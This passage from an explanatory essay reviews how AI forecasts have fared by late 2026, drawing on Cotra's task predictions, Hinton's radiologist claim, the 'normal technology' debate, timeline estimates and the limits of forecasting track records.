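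That revision may have gone too far. METR's November results, described earlier, indicate that the best models can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Forty hours would be at the top of her original range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

In January she had also chosen ten tasks and given AI roughly an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

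| Field | Easier task | August | Harder task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match top players at Slay the Spire 2, a card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
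| Making games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had managed two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, with more than four months to go. She estimates that the milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Two AI models helped her score the tasks and sometimes scored them more generously than she did. She also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI.

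The wedding and the mathematics paper show how hard it is to compare tasks in advance. In January, Cotra gave AI the same chance of doing each. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and Cotra's only doubt was whether it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. But nobody had reported a wedding planned entirely by AI, though a company that could offer one would find plenty of customers. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in minutes, but a wedding plan that looks sound can still fail if a caterer never replies.

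### Jobs, growth and the radiologists

Forecasters have been most accurate about the wider economy, mainly because they expected little change. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. National statistics have so far matched this forecast. But it was an easy one to get right, since employment and GDP rarely change abruptly, and it doesn't show that the same people would recognise the start of a boom.

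In the best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists a decade later. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake.

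Hinton was partly right about the technology, since programs learned to find particular abnormalities in scans, in some tests about as well as specialists. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, discusses unclear results with other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. If reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time, the radiologist can handle 25% more patients. If doctors then order 25% more scans because results come back sooner, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

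The failure of Hinton's forecast is good evidence that adding a few years to a forecast about a task doesn't make it a forecast about a job. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, because Hinton was talking about narrow systems that each recognised certain patterns in images, and a general model might eventually do some of the discussion and planning as well.

### Whether AI will spread at an ordinary speed

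The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Electricity was normal in their sense, and it changed nearly everything. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually because, after someone invents a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Those steps happen only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous.

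A run of impressive results doesn't refute this argument, because a new model can prove a theorem while hospitals keep working as before. The light use of AI in most offices fits the argument, as do the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks, which did not surprise Kapoor.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he argues that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for abilities AI lacks. Skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once. An AI as capable as a person would fit in even faster, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Firms hire people all the time, so they would hardly wait decades to hire cheaper AI workers.

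Patel's argument is convincing for an AI that can do a whole job. It applies less well to today's models, which do parts of jobs, because firms have to rearrange the rest of the work around them. So both sides may be right at different times, with slow change while AI assists workers and much faster change if it can fully replace them.

Revenue gives some idea of how far off that is. Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller. The gap at the time was closer to three orders of magnitude, since $30 billion is about a thousandth of $30 trillion. By September 2026, revenue was $115 billion, or about 1/260 of $30 trillion. Revenue has grown very fast for a normal technology, but it is still a tiny fraction of the pay for the work AI would have to replace.

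Investors face the same question of timing. Wiblin estimated in July that large technology companies were spending about $600 billion on AI in 2026 and would need roughly that much revenue every year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined figure in September was about a fifth of that, though other companies sell AI too. Late returns would be a serious problem if the chips wore out first, but some AI chips are still in full use after six to eight years, and the cost of renting one 2022 chip model rose by half in the months after December 2025. Owners may therefore have longer to earn their money back than is usually assumed in accounting.

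### The charge of hype

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have long warned against exaggerated claims for language models. In 2021 they co-wrote a well-known paper that called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together in likely patterns without understanding them. The case against hype doesn't depend on that view. AI companies profit when people believe their products are about to transform the world, they choose which results to publish, and many benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named for. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the missed deadlines in AI Forecast Ledger are good evidence for these points.

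But some evidence doesn't depend on trusting a company's description. A Lean proof is correct regardless of who found it or what they stand to gain. Customers also keep paying, and according to Wiblin, the share of Anthropic's revenue left after the cost of running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so the company isn't just using investors' money to subsidize sales. A useful product can still be overpraised, and a company's claims about next year need separate checking even when this year's product works.

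### Longer and shorter timelines

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI cites him as an example of someone who expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but still has long timelines, because good scores may be weak evidence that AI can do real jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. He also gave a chance of about 20% that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. These estimates put him closer to people who expect a transformation soon than the label "long timelines" implies.

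Most experts are more cautious than either side. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The term meant an AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

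Those who expect a transformation within a few years rely heavily on the argument that AI will speed up AI research. A reader makes this argument well in a comment below Patel's essay. Suppose AI needs a new way of learning that is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace. A few years from now, 5 to 15 of those years would remain. If models by then write nearly all the code and suggest good experiments, they could cut the remaining time to one to three years, even without having the new way of learning themselves.

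How soon that happens depends strongly on how much AI already helps. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, estimates that AI makes programming twice as fast. It assumes that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, which would make programming 17 times as fast after 20 months. The update also gives 1.04 times as a kind of lower bound for today's speed, based on METR's trials. From that starting point, the same growth would reach only 1.6 times in 20 months.

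Nobody yet knows which starting point is right, and people at AI companies tend to report much larger gains than those measured in trials. Programming is also only part of research, so choosing good experiments could become the bottleneck. Todd reports that events have so far moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's most dramatic steps are still to come, and this early match is weak evidence for them.

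### Two changes of mind

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. By December he had tried newer programming agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes this reversal, and similar ones among many other programmers, mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, the first model they could leave to do a sizeable project without expecting it to go wrong in the first few minutes.

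Karpathy had good reason to change his mind about programming, which he knows as well as almost anyone, but it isn't clear that he should have changed his mind about other work. If progress comes from practice and automatic scoring, as in his explanation described earlier, programming should advance first. Wiblin adds that the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job, had not visibly changed. The models had just become less likely to make a mistake at each step.

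Opinion also changed more abruptly than the models did. The ECI had been rising at its faster pace since September 2024, through both the pessimism of autumn 2025 and the excitement of that winter. A steady rise in reliability can look like a sudden breakthrough to users, because an agent that fails slightly too often to be useful starts saving them hours once it fails slightly less.

Patel remained sceptical for longer, and in December 2025 he expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. AI companies were paying experts to build practice tasks for web browsers and Excel, which he thought would be pointless if models could soon learn such things by themselves. Patel also described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a certain type of cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to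 train a model for it. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently. No one will build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory, so people are valuable for their ability to learn these tasks on the job.

In November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

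The mathematics is better evidence for the first half of that forecast than for the second. In December, Patel thought it very implausible that a model without a child's ability to learn could invent a better way of learning. Models with the same limitation have since found ideas that mathematicians had missed for decades, which makes his objection much weaker. But a proof can be checked at once, while an experiment in training AI can take weeks and give unclear results. Unless AI research produces that better way of learning, the biologist's work with the dots is no easier to automate than it was a year ago.

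### What a track record can prove

The failed forecasts are not fully independent, because scores on different benchmarks rise together. Someone who expected progress to slow in 2025 was bound to forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons alike, which is closer to one mistake than three. Todd makes the same point about his own forecasts, which often fell between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. If progress slows in 2027, the people whose forecasts now look best could be wrong on every question at once.

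Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If someone predicts 32% by December and the score reaches 94% in September, the forecast has already failed, but a forecast of 99% could still come true, even if it looks unlikely. Todd wrote his review in October, and Cotra first went back to her predictions in March because one of them already seemed too low. The misses were so large that Todd and Cotra would probably have found many underestimates anyway, but overestimates can't be counted fairly until the deadlines pass.

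Choosing the questions matters as much. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Whether that 48% success rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. Wording can also distort a result. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress in 2030, but the published report treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

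People who are good at predicting technology may be no better than others at predicting its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting how the world would develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that its political and cultural forecasts mostly did not. Researchers can extrapolate from past growth in computing power, but they have no comparable trend for predicting how a parliament or a profession will react.

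The largest test so far is a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $4.50 or less per kilogram by 2024, but it was still $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the typical forecaster did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

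Participants whose short-run forecasts were more accurate also did not share a particular view of long-run risks. The record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's view of 2050. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
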